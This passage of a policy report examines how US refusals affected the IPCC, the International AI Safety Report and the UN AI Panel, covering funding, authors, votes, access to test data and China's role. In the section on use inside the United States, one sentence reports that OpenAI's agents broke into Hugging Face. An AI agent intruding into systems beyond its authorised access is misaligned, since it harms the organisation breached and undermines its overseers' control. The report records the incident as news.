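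The IPCC had found that keeping warming below 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by 45% by 2030. This finding had no formal place in the talks in 2019, but in November 2021 all the parties, including the four that had refused to welcome it, adopted the Glasgow Climate Pact. The pact recognises that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, and to net zero around the middle of the century (World and Japan Database, 2021).

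The report probably helped persuade countries to adopt the 1.5°C figure. Carbon Brief's *COP26* lists it among the reasons why the extra damage from 2°C of warming had become clearer since 2015. But by COP26 the United States also had a new president, who had rejoined the Paris Agreement, and small island states had been pressing for 1.5°C since before the report existed. Nobody can tell how much difference the report made, or whether countries would have adopted the figure sooner if the committee had welcomed the report in 2018. The dispute may even have helped by bringing the report more press coverage.

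REDD-Monitor, a website critical of carbon trading, doubted at the time that either word would make any difference, since nobody at the conference was negotiating over keeping fossil fuels in the ground. The criticism is partly fair, because the Glasgow text includes the 45% cut in global emissions needed to limit warming to 1.5°C but doesn't oblige any country to make that cut. Still, Saudi Arabia's negotiators spent two conferences resisting the report, so they presumably thought its wording could harm their interests.

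### The funding cut of 2017

The first Trump administration gave the IPCC no money in 2017, though it continued to attend the meetings. The year before, the United States had given CHF 1.96 million, which was 45% of all contributions the IPCC recorded.

European governments stepped in quickly. BBC News' *Europe steps in to cover US shortfall in funding climate science* quotes President Emmanuel Macron of France telling that year's climate conference, "I propose that Europe replace America." According to IPCC (2018), several governments also promised money at a conference lunch hosted by the heads of the two UN agencies that founded the IPCC.

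The IPCC's accounts show that donors kept these promises. The table gives recorded contributions in millions of Swiss francs.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.96 | 0 | 0.39 |
| All other donors | 2.42 | 4.62 | 13.38 |
| Total | 4.38 | 4.62 | 13.77 |

Britain, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland increased their contributions the most in 2017. The recorded increase in 2018 overstates the real one, because the IPCC counts some pledges in the year a government makes them. France's CHF 5.5 million that year included CHF 4.7 million that it was to pay between 2019 and 2022. The money received is a better guide, and it rose from CHF 5.1 million in 2017 to CHF 8.1 million in 2018 (IPCC, 2019). The number of donors had also grown, from 23 in 2013 to 39 in 2018, with Singapore, South Africa and Tanzania giving for the first time.

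In 2017 the IPCC spent CHF 1.15 million more than it received, but its finances recovered the next year and it completed its sixth assessment in 2023. The American share of its funding was large, but the amount was tiny compared with national budgets, so a few willing governments could cover it.

The increase had causes besides the American cut. Climate Home News' *EU and others to fill UN climate science funding gap* reports that the panel was already looking for ways to raise money before Trump's announcement, because governments in general had become less generous. Its reserves were due to run out at the end of 2017. The IPCC had begun a fundraising campaign in 2016, and some of the new money would probably have come anyway. But the open American refusal gave Macron an occasion to make a public promise, which a routine budget warning would not have done.

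### The American exit of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut American participation in the IPCC as well as funding. In February 2025, it prevented American officials from attending an IPCC plenary in Hangzhou, China. According to Carbon Brief, this was the first plenary the United States had missed since the IPCC's founding in 1988. It also missed the next one, in Lima in October. The government stopped nominating authors too. NASA ended the contract for the technical support unit of the working group on mitigation, which gives the authors scientific and practical help. It also abolished the post of NASA chief scientist, held by Katherine Calvin, one of the group's two co-chairs.

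On 7 January 2026, President Trump formally ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, IPBES and the climate convention. The administration had identified them as "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful", according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026). For UN bodies, the presidential memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States had already stopped participating in and funding the IPCC.

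The IPCC replied the next day that participation is "voluntary, free and open" to all members of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". Its chair, Jim Skea, said work on the reports was under way and that the panel's attention "remains firmly on the delivery of these reports".

Countries don't formally join or leave the IPCC, so a later administration could return just by sending a delegation. The United States has returned to an international body before. It left UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, in the 1980s, rejoined in 2002, left again in 2019, rejoined in 2023, and announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

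#### What the United States had contributed

By the middle of 2025, the United States had given CHF 53.4 million of the CHF 177.2 million in voluntary contributions recorded since 1989, or about 30%. The European Union, the next-largest donor, had given less than a quarter as much. In 2024, the last year it paid, the United States contributed CHF 1.45 million, or 27% of that year's total.

The United States had also supplied staff and dozens of authors, and had paid the authors' travel costs. Its delegates had been among the most active in negotiating the summaries.

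#### Who does the work now

The Hangzhou meeting went ahead without the Americans. Governments there agreed on the outlines of all three working group reports and on a decision that let them start nominating authors, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025).

Other countries replaced at least part of the lost staff support. By October 2025, the IPCC's budget had a new line of about CHF 905,000 for a support unit in Malaysia for the mitigation group. The money came from contributions that Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States had set aside for it. American contributions from 2023 and 2024 were therefore still helping to pay for the unit after NASA had ended its contract.

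American universities and research institutions took over the nominations by forming the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, since observer organisations can also propose authors. Harvey and Schonhardt (2026), in *The IPCC said humans cause climate change*, report that the alliance nominated 282 people in 2025 and that the IPCC approved 63 American scientists as authors. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors at American institutions across the three main reports. IPCC (2026) puts the total at 664 authors, so the American share is between 8% and 10%, depending on the count.

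That is a substantial share for a country whose government nominated nobody. But American authors used to include many scientists from federal agencies such as NASA and NOAA, which run much of the country's climate research. Pamela McElwee, who chairs the alliance's steering committee, told Harvey and Schonhardt that the number of federal scientists willing to be nominated "dropped precipitously". University researchers can replace them, but they may not know the agencies' data and models as well.

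The State Department usually paid for American authors to travel to meetings. The alliance now raises money for this, with help from several philanthropies. The seventh assessment is due to run until 2029, and private donors can withdraw their support before then as easily as a government can.

#### The money has not come back this time

In 2017, the other donors nearly doubled their contributions within a year. There has been no similar increase since 2025. In the first half of that year, the IPCC took in CHF 1.2 million and spent CHF 2.9 million, which it could do because it had started the year with CHF 17.8 million in cash. In March 2026, the head of the UN Environment Programme told governments that spending had exceeded contributions for several years, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) warned that the fund would soon run out if this continued.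 An IPCC official said at climate talks in Bonn that the panel had received only 19% of its approved 2026 budget by the middle of the year, according to the Pacific news service PINA.

The 19% is partly a matter of timing, since donors tend to pay late in the year. In 2018, a very good year, only about a third of the money had arrived by the end of June. But there is a shortfall, and the 2027 budget is still only partial.

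The American exit seems to explain only part of the IPCC's budget shortfall, though news reports have tended to blame it. Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026) lists the shortfall among the challenges the panel faces without substantial American involvement, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) describes a budget under pressure "following the US withdrawal". But the IPCC's own table shows that recorded contributions fell from CHF 8.8 million in 2023 to CHF 5.3 million in 2024, when the United States was still paying and gave slightly more than the year before. Nearly nine-tenths of the fall came from the European Union, whose contribution dropped from CHF 3.1 million to CHF 40,000. The EU has always paid irregularly, so the drop may have little to do with its support for the panel. The IPCC was nevertheless already short of money when it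 lost its largest donor, the United States.

#### What nobody can observe yet

Governments have not yet approved any report of the seventh assessment, so the American exit has not affected the wording of a summary. The first summary it could affect should be that of a special report on cities, which governments were scheduled to approve in March 2027.

Experts disagree about what difference the American absence will make, and most have commented on the climate talks rather than the IPCC. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Carbon Brief that the Trump administration "would have only messed things up", so negotiations may go better without it. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, thinks agreement may become harder, because the United States has often acted as a broker between other countries. Both effects could occur at the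 IPCC. A delegation from this administration would probably have fought many findings, but the delegations that fought hardest over earlier summaries are still there, and the others have lost an experienced participant that sometimes helped find a compromise.

Some of the panel's current troubles, including the deadlock over its schedule, began before the American exit. Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* quotes the geographer Mike Hulme, who sees "a fraying of the tacit assumptions that held the IPCC together". If Hulme is right, the exit may have resulted from this fraying as much as it contributed to it.

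It is also hard to tell whether leaving changed the American government's own use of the reports. The government is unlikely to use them under Trump, but it had rejected the science before it left. The climate scientist Robert Kopp told Harvey and Schonhardt that the United States was removing itself from the evidence that other countries accept. He added that, since it would not be negotiating over climate anyway, "maybe it doesn't matter much".

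American scientists may find it harder to take part in IPBES, the biodiversity body, without their government's help than they have at the IPCC, because IPBES relies mainly on government nominees. The IPCC's experience is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects on IPBES.

### How much can four episodes prove?

The table lists the two American breaks with the IPCC separately because the United States kept participating in 2017 but stopped in 2025. "Production" refers to whether experts could finish the report, "content" to what it contained, and "political use" to what governments did with it.

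| Episode | Production | Content | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAASTD, 2008 | No effect: the experts had already written it | Disputed passages stayed, with the objections in an annex | Unclear |
| Katowice, 2018 | No effect: the IPCC had already published it | No effect on the report | No formal place in the 2019 talks; central figure adopted in 2021 |
| US funding cut, 2017 | A deficit for one year, then more money than before | No known effect | No known effect |
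| US exit, 2025–26 | Lost money, staff and federal scientists; authors still at work | Unknown until governments approve a summary | Too early to tell |

The table gives only weak support to the conclusion that assessments survive refusals. At Johannesburg and Katowice, the refusal came after the experts had finished, so it could not have stopped them. The two breaks with the IPCC are better tests of whether experts can still produce an assessment when a major state leaves, but one of those breaks is ongoing.

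Even three clear survivals would not prove much. If a major state's refusal ruined one assessment in three, three in a row would still survive about 30% of the time (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅔) by luck. The episodes are also far from independent. The United States took part in all four, and three of them concern the IPCC, which has had decades to build donors, authors and a role in treaty negotiations. A young body with one or two donors might not have survived the same treatment.

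The selection is probably biased as well. The table could not include assessments that governments never commissioned because they expected a powerful state to oppose them, or findings that authors left out to avoid a refusal, since both would leave little trace. These omissions would make refusals look less harmful than they are.

The episodes somewhat better support the narrower claim that a state can weaken a text more by staying than by leaving. Saudi Arabia and its allies were able to keep the 1.5°C findings out of the formal talks in 2019 because the committee needed their agreement. The United States gave up its say over the outlines of three reports by not going to Hangzhou, and the other governments agreed on them without it. A similar example from outside scientific assessment came in 2025, when the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs, and their negotiators with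 the loss of visas, if they backed a plan to cut ships' emissions at the International Maritime Organization. Governments failed to reach consensus and delayed the plan. That organization is not among the 66 that the United States has said it will leave.

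## What did the United States decline to support, and on what grounds?

The United States broke less completely with the two AI assessments than with the IPCC. It commented on drafts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report but kept its name off the final version. It let the resolution creating the UN Panel pass in August 2025, then voted against appointing the panel's members six months later. It explained that vote at length but gave no official reason for keeping its name off the report.

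### The Safety Report

In July 2025, the official list of the Expert Advisory Panel still included a US nominee from the Department of Commerce. When the next edition came out in February 2026, Bengio said the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

Governments do not formally sign the report, so Bengio presumably meant that the United States had kept its name off that list. The country seems to have done the work that would normally have put it there. Bengio did not say who had commented or what they had objected to.

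The Commerce Department did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision. The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been avoiding any international statements on AI. The second explanation fits its other behaviour. It had declined to sign the Paris AI summit's nonbinding declaration a year earlier, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. It had also ordered the US exit from the IPCC only weeks before the decision.

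There is some support for the first explanation too. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation to the AI summit in New Delhi later in February. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. An edition limited to emerging risks is close to what he was criticising. But he did not mention the report, and it is odd that the administration commented on the drafts if it had ruled out supporting the report from the start.

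### From consensus to a recorded vote

The United States could have asked for a vote on the resolution that created the UN Panel, but did not. The United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the August meeting, shows the American delegate thanking Costa Rica and Spain for guiding the text to consensus. The delegate then described the panel as a "non-binding" scientific process and said the Global Dialogue did not need to end in negotiated areas of common understanding.

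The United States formally dissociated itself only from the resolution's references to gender and to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. A state dissociates itself from a passage by putting its lack of support on record without blocking the passage's adoption. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution.

The United States took a much harsher position a month later. At a Security Council debate on 24 September, Kratsios said that it would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, as Axios (2025) reported. He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that he said stand in the way of progress, according to the transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025). The next day, the United States was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue.

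Other American statements that week were milder. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, President Trump proposed using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention and hoped that the UN could "play a constructive role". The State Department told reporters that its policy was to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). CSIS therefore overstates the American position when it says that the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives".

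When the Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 proposed experts for the panel on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the whole list. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote, which may mean only that their delegates were out of the room. AP reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

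Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian AI policy expert who Ukraine said had a management job at a state-owned bank. Paraguay and Tunisia did not explain their votes at the meeting. The United States was therefore the only government there to argue against the panel itself.

The United States did not attend the launch, but in July 2026 Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the panel presented its first report. Brookings describes this participation as "at the working level" and says her remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty.

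"Withdrawal" fairly describes the United States' absence from the launch, but not most of its other acts. People often use the word for all of them. CSIS, for example, wrote in 2025 that the United States "withdraws from international conversations".

| Date | What the United States did | Type of act |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Let the resolution on the UN Panel pass, with reservations | Acceptance, with limits |
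| September 2025 | Rejected global governance of AI and missed the launch of the Dialogue | Opposition |
| By February 2026 | Commented on the Safety Report but did not sign the final version | Refusal |
| 12 February 2026 | Asked for a vote on the UN Panel's members and voted no | Opposition |
| July 2026 | Sent an adviser to speak at the Global Dialogue | Participation without support |

A government withdraws when it leaves an assessment body it belonged to or stops paying for it, as the United States did at the IPCC. The United States could not withdraw from the UN Panel this way, because the panel's members are individuals and the United States was not a donor. The Safety Report is harder to classify, because the United States had been on its Expert Advisory Panel and no longer is. "Refusal" is the better word for the 2026 edition, because the United States commented on drafts before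 declining to support it. If it sends nobody for the next edition, it would be fair to call that a withdrawal.

### The American case against the UN Panel

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission to the UN, set out the objections just before the February vote. The UN transcript, *General Assembly*, contains her full statement.

Lovelace's first argument was about sovereignty. She said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 cites Chinese companies' attempts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance as an example of such influence.

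She also called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She traced what she saw as overreach to the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreements that led to the panel, which she said would propose UN regulation of AI.

The third argument was economic and strategic. AI will shape competition between countries, and Lovelace accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" it. Kratsios had argued more broadly at the Security Council that too much regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. In New Delhi he compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view could have brought abundance if the world had not abandoned it for decades.

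The comparison with nuclear power is a serious argument about the downsides of caution. It is stronger against particular regulations than against the two assessments, which summarize the evidence without recommending how cautious governments should be.

Finally, Lovelace complained that the UN had chosen the members behind closed doors and too quickly. She said governments had not had time to find candidates "who would represent their core interests".

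Lovelace said that the United States had "consistently" opposed UN regulation of AI. American doubts about new UN bodies predate Trump's second term. Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* that the Biden administration, in a confidential paper in April 2024, called it "premature" to propose new UN mechanisms for governing AI. But earlier administrations supported some international efforts on AI, and they did not treat concern about its risks as an ideology. The Biden administration backed the Bletchley Declaration and led a General Assembly resolution on AI, and the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI.

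### How other governments replied

The simplest reply is that the panel cannot make rules. After the vote, El Salvador and Estonia, which co-chaired the Global Dialogue, repeated that the panel's reports are to be "non-prescriptive". The United States had accepted much the same point in August, when it called the panel non-binding. The UN also has experience assessing science, for example through its committee on radiation.

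But some of the panel's supporters want it to lead to rules. The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" for AI and said the panel's findings should inform the Dialogue. Mexico hoped the Dialogue would lead to safety standards and regulatory frameworks. China described the UN as the main channel for governing AI globally and asked the panel for "recommendations", which the panel's mandate does not provide for.

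A government that opposes global rules on AI can therefore reasonably see the panel as a first step towards them. But governments would have to negotiate any rules separately, so opposing the panel's reports is an odd way to prevent them. The 2027 talks on "common understandings" are a more obvious thing to oppose, and the United States had already objected to that part of the resolution in August.

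The two sides also mean different things by sovereignty. The Group of 77 argued that impartial scientific advice would help developing countries build "technological autonomy". A government that cannot test AI systems itself must rely on what developers or foreign governments tell it, so a shared assessment could make it more independent. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that real sovereignty means "owning and using best-in-class technology", and offered American systems and finance to help countries achieve this, which also suits American exporters. A country could want both impartial advice and the best technology.

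Spain, also speaking for Costa Rica, answered the sovereignty argument more directly, saying that AI makes countries depend on each other in ways no state can govern alone. This point supports international cooperation, but not necessarily through the UN.

None of the speakers dealt directly with the argument about competition. Competition may well explain why the United States is wary of global rules, since it has most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and more to lose from limits on its use, but the panel cannot make an American company reveal a secret or delay a model.

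According to AP, UN Secretary-General Guterres said that the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO had independently reviewed the candidates for membership. His statement answers Lovelace's complaint that UN agencies were not properly consulted, but it does not explain why he chose these 40 members.

Her complaint about representing "core interests" conflicts with the panel's design, because members serve in a personal capacity. Britain had said in August that the limit of two members per nationality did not give any delegation "a role in designating members". On this point the United States was closer to Iran, which wanted governments to control the selection, than to the richer countries that had opposed any government influence.

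The list did include two Americans: Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining and high-performance computing at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado.

The European Union called the panel "high-level and balanced" in a statement that Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined. Britain also voted in favour, but urged the members to agree on how they would handle evidence and conflicts of opinion, and to publish those procedures. Britain thus shared the American concern about transparency but wanted to address it after the panel was appointed, while the United States treated it as a reason not to appoint these members.

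### What the administration supported instead

The administration has taken some AI risks seriously in arrangements it controls. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to certain frontier models, for up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The government uses a classified process to decide which models the scheme covers.

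Accounts differ on what officials are supposed to do with this access. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) says they will review the models for cybersecurity and national security risks. Brookings notes that the order does not directly mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days other than identifying which models it covers.

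The US government tests models under separate agreements. In May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American nominee for the Safety Report, was therefore expanding its own work on AI risk in the months after the refusal. These agreements could give American officials information about unreleased models that the writers of the two international assessments have no right to see.

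The administration's main project abroad is Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of computer chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. At its second summit, in June 2026, ten partners joined, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The new partners included the EU and Germany, as well as Costa Rica, which had co-led the negotiations on the UN Panel, and El Salvador, which co-chaired the Dialogue. These governments evidently saw no need to choose between Pax Silica and the UN initiatives. Pax Silica does not assess the evidence on AI risk, so it is not a substitute for either report.

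The administration has not rejected every UN process on technology either. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, United States diplomats called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". But in its *Explanation of vote* from the same committee, the United States said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution about the security of information technology.

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, described the position in June 2026 as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw possible benefits in working with other countries against cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. According to Nextgov, he said the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

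The United States has since agreed to a dialogue on AI with China, after a summit in September 2026. It is evidently willing to talk to an authoritarian government despite the fear of authoritarian influence that Lovelace described in February. It can veto any conclusion in talks between two countries, but it lost the General Assembly vote 117 to 2.

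## What has the American refusal changed for AI assessments?

Ten months after the United States refused to endorse the International AI Safety Report, there was no public sign that the report had lost a writer, a donor or the support of another government as a result. Few governments had openly relied on the report before the refusal, so their use of it could not fall much. A loss of evidence is harder to rule out, because in 2026 American officials began to examine more of the leading companies' models before release and have not published how they judge the models.

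### Where governments had used the report before

The clearest early uses were in California, home to many of the leading AI companies. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom asked three experts for advice on governing generative AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) borrows the Safety Report's definition of artificial general intelligence as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. Bengio reviewed a draft of the California report.

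Besides borrowing a definition, Bommasani and colleagues offered principles for lawmakers, such as protecting whistleblowers and setting up a system for reporting harmful incidents. The writers of an international assessment may not do this. SB 53, a 2025 California law on the most advanced models, has rules on reporting incidents. According to Brookings, these rules draw on both the California report and the Safety Report. The Safety Report thus helped to shape a legal duty even though it makes no recommendations, and the federal government played no part in creating that duty.

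The European case is less clear. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security names a RAND report on protecting models from theft, but not the Safety Report. If the Safety Report influenced the code, it probably did so through people who worked on both. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the chapter. Daniel Privitera, the group's vice-chair, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, advised on the 2026 edition of the Safety Report.

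The code lists four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Safety Report covers all four, but the Bletchley Declaration had already named misuse, control and cybersecurity in 2023, so the overlap may reflect a shared starting point.

The UK government records that Bengio's team also presented the report at summits, with the interim version in Seoul and the first full edition in Paris. These presentations suggest that the hosts wanted ministers to hear the findings, but they don't show that any minister acted on them. The clear cases before February 2026 are therefore the two in California, with the European code as a possible third.

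### Authors and advisers

The IPCC lost many American federal scientists when the United States left, but the Safety Report had no federal scientists to lose. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 edition, nine of whom worked at American universities, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford. Seven of the 24 senior advisers also worked at American universities. Bengio recruits the writers and senior advisers himself, so the only position that depended on the American government was its nominee's seat on the Expert Advisory Panel.

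The team had finished the 2026 edition by the time the refusal became public, so the next edition will be the first that the refusal could affect. American academics might hesitate to join a project that their government has declined to support, especially if they depend on federal grants. There is no sign of this yet. International work of this kind has continued. In August 2026, AI researchers from several continents published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), another joint report meant to help governments.

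### Money and staff

The American refusal has cost the Safety Report no money, as far as anyone has reported, because Britain pays for the writing and no American agency supplied the report's staff.

The UN Panel is more exposed to American funding decisions, though only indirectly. It relies partly on the UN's existing resources, and the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget. Late American payments would hurt the panel, but they would have hurt it just as much if the United States had voted for its members.

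### Access to test data

A refusal could do the most harm by leaving the report's writers less informed about unpublished government test results. Having an American nominee never gave them a right to see those results, but an official who reads a draft can warn them that a passage no longer matches what government testers are finding. A government that supports a report also has more reason to share results.

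The American government now has more information that it could share with the assessments. *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. *AISN #79* reports that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The two assessments therefore cannot verify how American officials decide that a model is dangerous.

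The refusal probably did not cause this secrecy. Details of what a model can hack would help attackers, so the White House would presumably have kept its framework private even with an American nominee still on the panel.

Europe may partly make up for the American refusal. Companies that sign the EU code promise to give the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models by the time they put it on the market. The report must contain all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. Companies normally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They also have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

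This gives a second major government, which supports both assessments, a detailed view of the leading models. But EU law protects the companies' confidential information, so assessors can count only on the shorter summaries that the companies publish. The gap between what governments know and what assessors can print has probably widened in 2026, but the American refusal explains little of that.

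### Use by other governments

Australia continued to publicise the report after the American refusal. In June, four months after the refusal, its Department of Industry, Science and Resources updated its page on the 2026 edition. There the department summarises the findings and says that uncertainty about AI's future "highlights a further need" for developers and policymakers to manage the risks. It describes the 2025 edition, which the United States did support, in much the same terms on another page. These pages are publicity rather than policy, but the department did not treat the 2026 edition as less important.

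The most substantial use of the Safety Report outside California may be in China. Some participants in a July 2026 Brookings discussion, speaking anonymously, said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and affect how people there track the risks. They did not say when this happened, and the categories are older than the 2026 edition, so Chinese officials may have adopted them before the American refusal. The categories are also broad enough that Chinese drafters could have arrived at them independently.

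Many governments may have a simpler reason for not using the report: it does not cover what they most want to know. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Global Dialogue in Geneva, governments were the only group to put building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A ministry will not learn how to train engineers or obtain computing power from a report on emerging risks, whoever has signed it.

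### Use inside the United States

The federal government was the user the report was most likely to lose, but the administration was already sceptical of international work on AI risk. Although the United States withheld its endorsement, it has still acted on one of the report's main subjects. Officials asked Anthropic to restrict its models because they were worried about cyberattacks, to which Bengio and colleagues devote a section.

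It is unclear how much Congress uses either assessment, since members and their staff can read a report without citing it. But an incident visibly moved some members. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, these members demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again, according to Hiscott and colleagues.

States do not need federal approval to use a report. California's law remains the best example, and Brookings reports that New York and California have coordinated how they define AI incidents. Neither state appears to have scaled back its efforts because of the refusal.

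### The behaviour of AI companies

American companies might have taken their government's refusal as a signal to stop cooperating. The leading developers that reviewed the 2026 edition did so before the refusal was public, so their reviews are not evidence of how they reacted to it.

The companies do not seem to have retreated from international bodies since then. In June 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI joined the leaders of the G7 countries for a working lunch in France. In July, executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined a UN-backed commission on AI alongside several heads of state. But taking part brings a company prestige and requires little of it, whereas sharing test results could embarrass it or help its rivals.

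Companies have been more hesitant about letting outsiders test their models. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The next edition's list of reviewers will be better evidence, particularly if a leading American developer is missing from it.

### How AI differs from climate change

The IPCC has kept working without the United States, but AI assessments face different conditions, some of which make an American refusal more damaging and some less.

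| | Climate change | AI | Effect on an American refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence | Scientists in many countries, who mostly publish it | A few companies, mostly in the United States | Costlier |
| Where the risk comes from | Every country; the largest emitter, China, produces about a third of the carbon dioxide | About 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% in China | Costlier |
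| How fast evidence ages | Over years | Over months | Costlier |
| Who must agree to the text | Governments | The experts | Matters less |
| How companies take part | Mostly through published research and observer groups | They publish test results and review drafts | Matters less |
| What outsiders can test | Much of the climate system | Models after release, but rarely before | Depends on the model |

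AI develops so quickly that unpublished tests of 2026 models would be mainly of historical interest by 2029. By contrast, if a new American administration returned to the IPCC that year, its scientists could still contribute decades of climate measurements that had lost none of their value.

The concentration of evidence matters most, but it makes the companies' cooperation more important than the government's endorsement. China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition, yet none of the 18 companies that reviewed the draft was Chinese. The United States is not on the list of countries, but the reviewers included five of the leading American or American-owned developers. The writers therefore arguably had better access to evidence from the United States, which refused, than from China, which took part.

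That could change if the American government not only withheld its endorsement but also discouraged companies from helping. It persuaded two companies in 2026 to limit who could use their models, so it could presumably also persuade them to keep test results from foreign assessors. Nobody has reported such a request. Losing those results would do far more damage than the refusal, because no other country could replace them the way European governments replaced American money at the IPCC.

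### Has China gained influence?

China has backed both assessments. It nominated an expert for the Safety Report and voted for the UN Panel's members, two of whom are Chinese: Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute. Chinese researchers have also promoted the Safety Report's results. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) summarised the report for the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai three weeks after its release.

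The same centre, CGAIG, welcomed the UN Panel's first report in *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). It praised the panel for placing poorer countries "at the center of governance" and noted that the panel credited Chinese developers with an important role in freely available models. It added that rich countries and a few foundations still provide most of the money for many such bodies, and argued that these donors should share ownership of the work as well as contributing their agendas.

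The American refusal has not obviously given China more say over the texts. Two of the Safety Report's 24 senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and seven work at American universities. The two countries have equal numbers of members on the UN Panel.

China's more ambitious project is a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. The 2026 Safety Report also lists 29 countries, but they are a very different group. No Western country signed the Shanghai agreement, and few African countries did.

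Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in 2025, before either American refusal, so the refusals did not prompt it. They may have made it easier to promote, since China can present itself as the large power that still wants to cooperate. Chinese officials describe the organization as a way to help countries develop their own AI, and it does not assess evidence. Participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments, and suggested that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing its models openly than through diplomacy.

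A smaller Chinese initiative could matter more to assessors, because the assessments lack independent tests more than anything else. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. If the project produced good tests and the United States stayed out, Chinese institutions would gain some influence over how the world measures AI, although assessors would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

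### The UN's larger role

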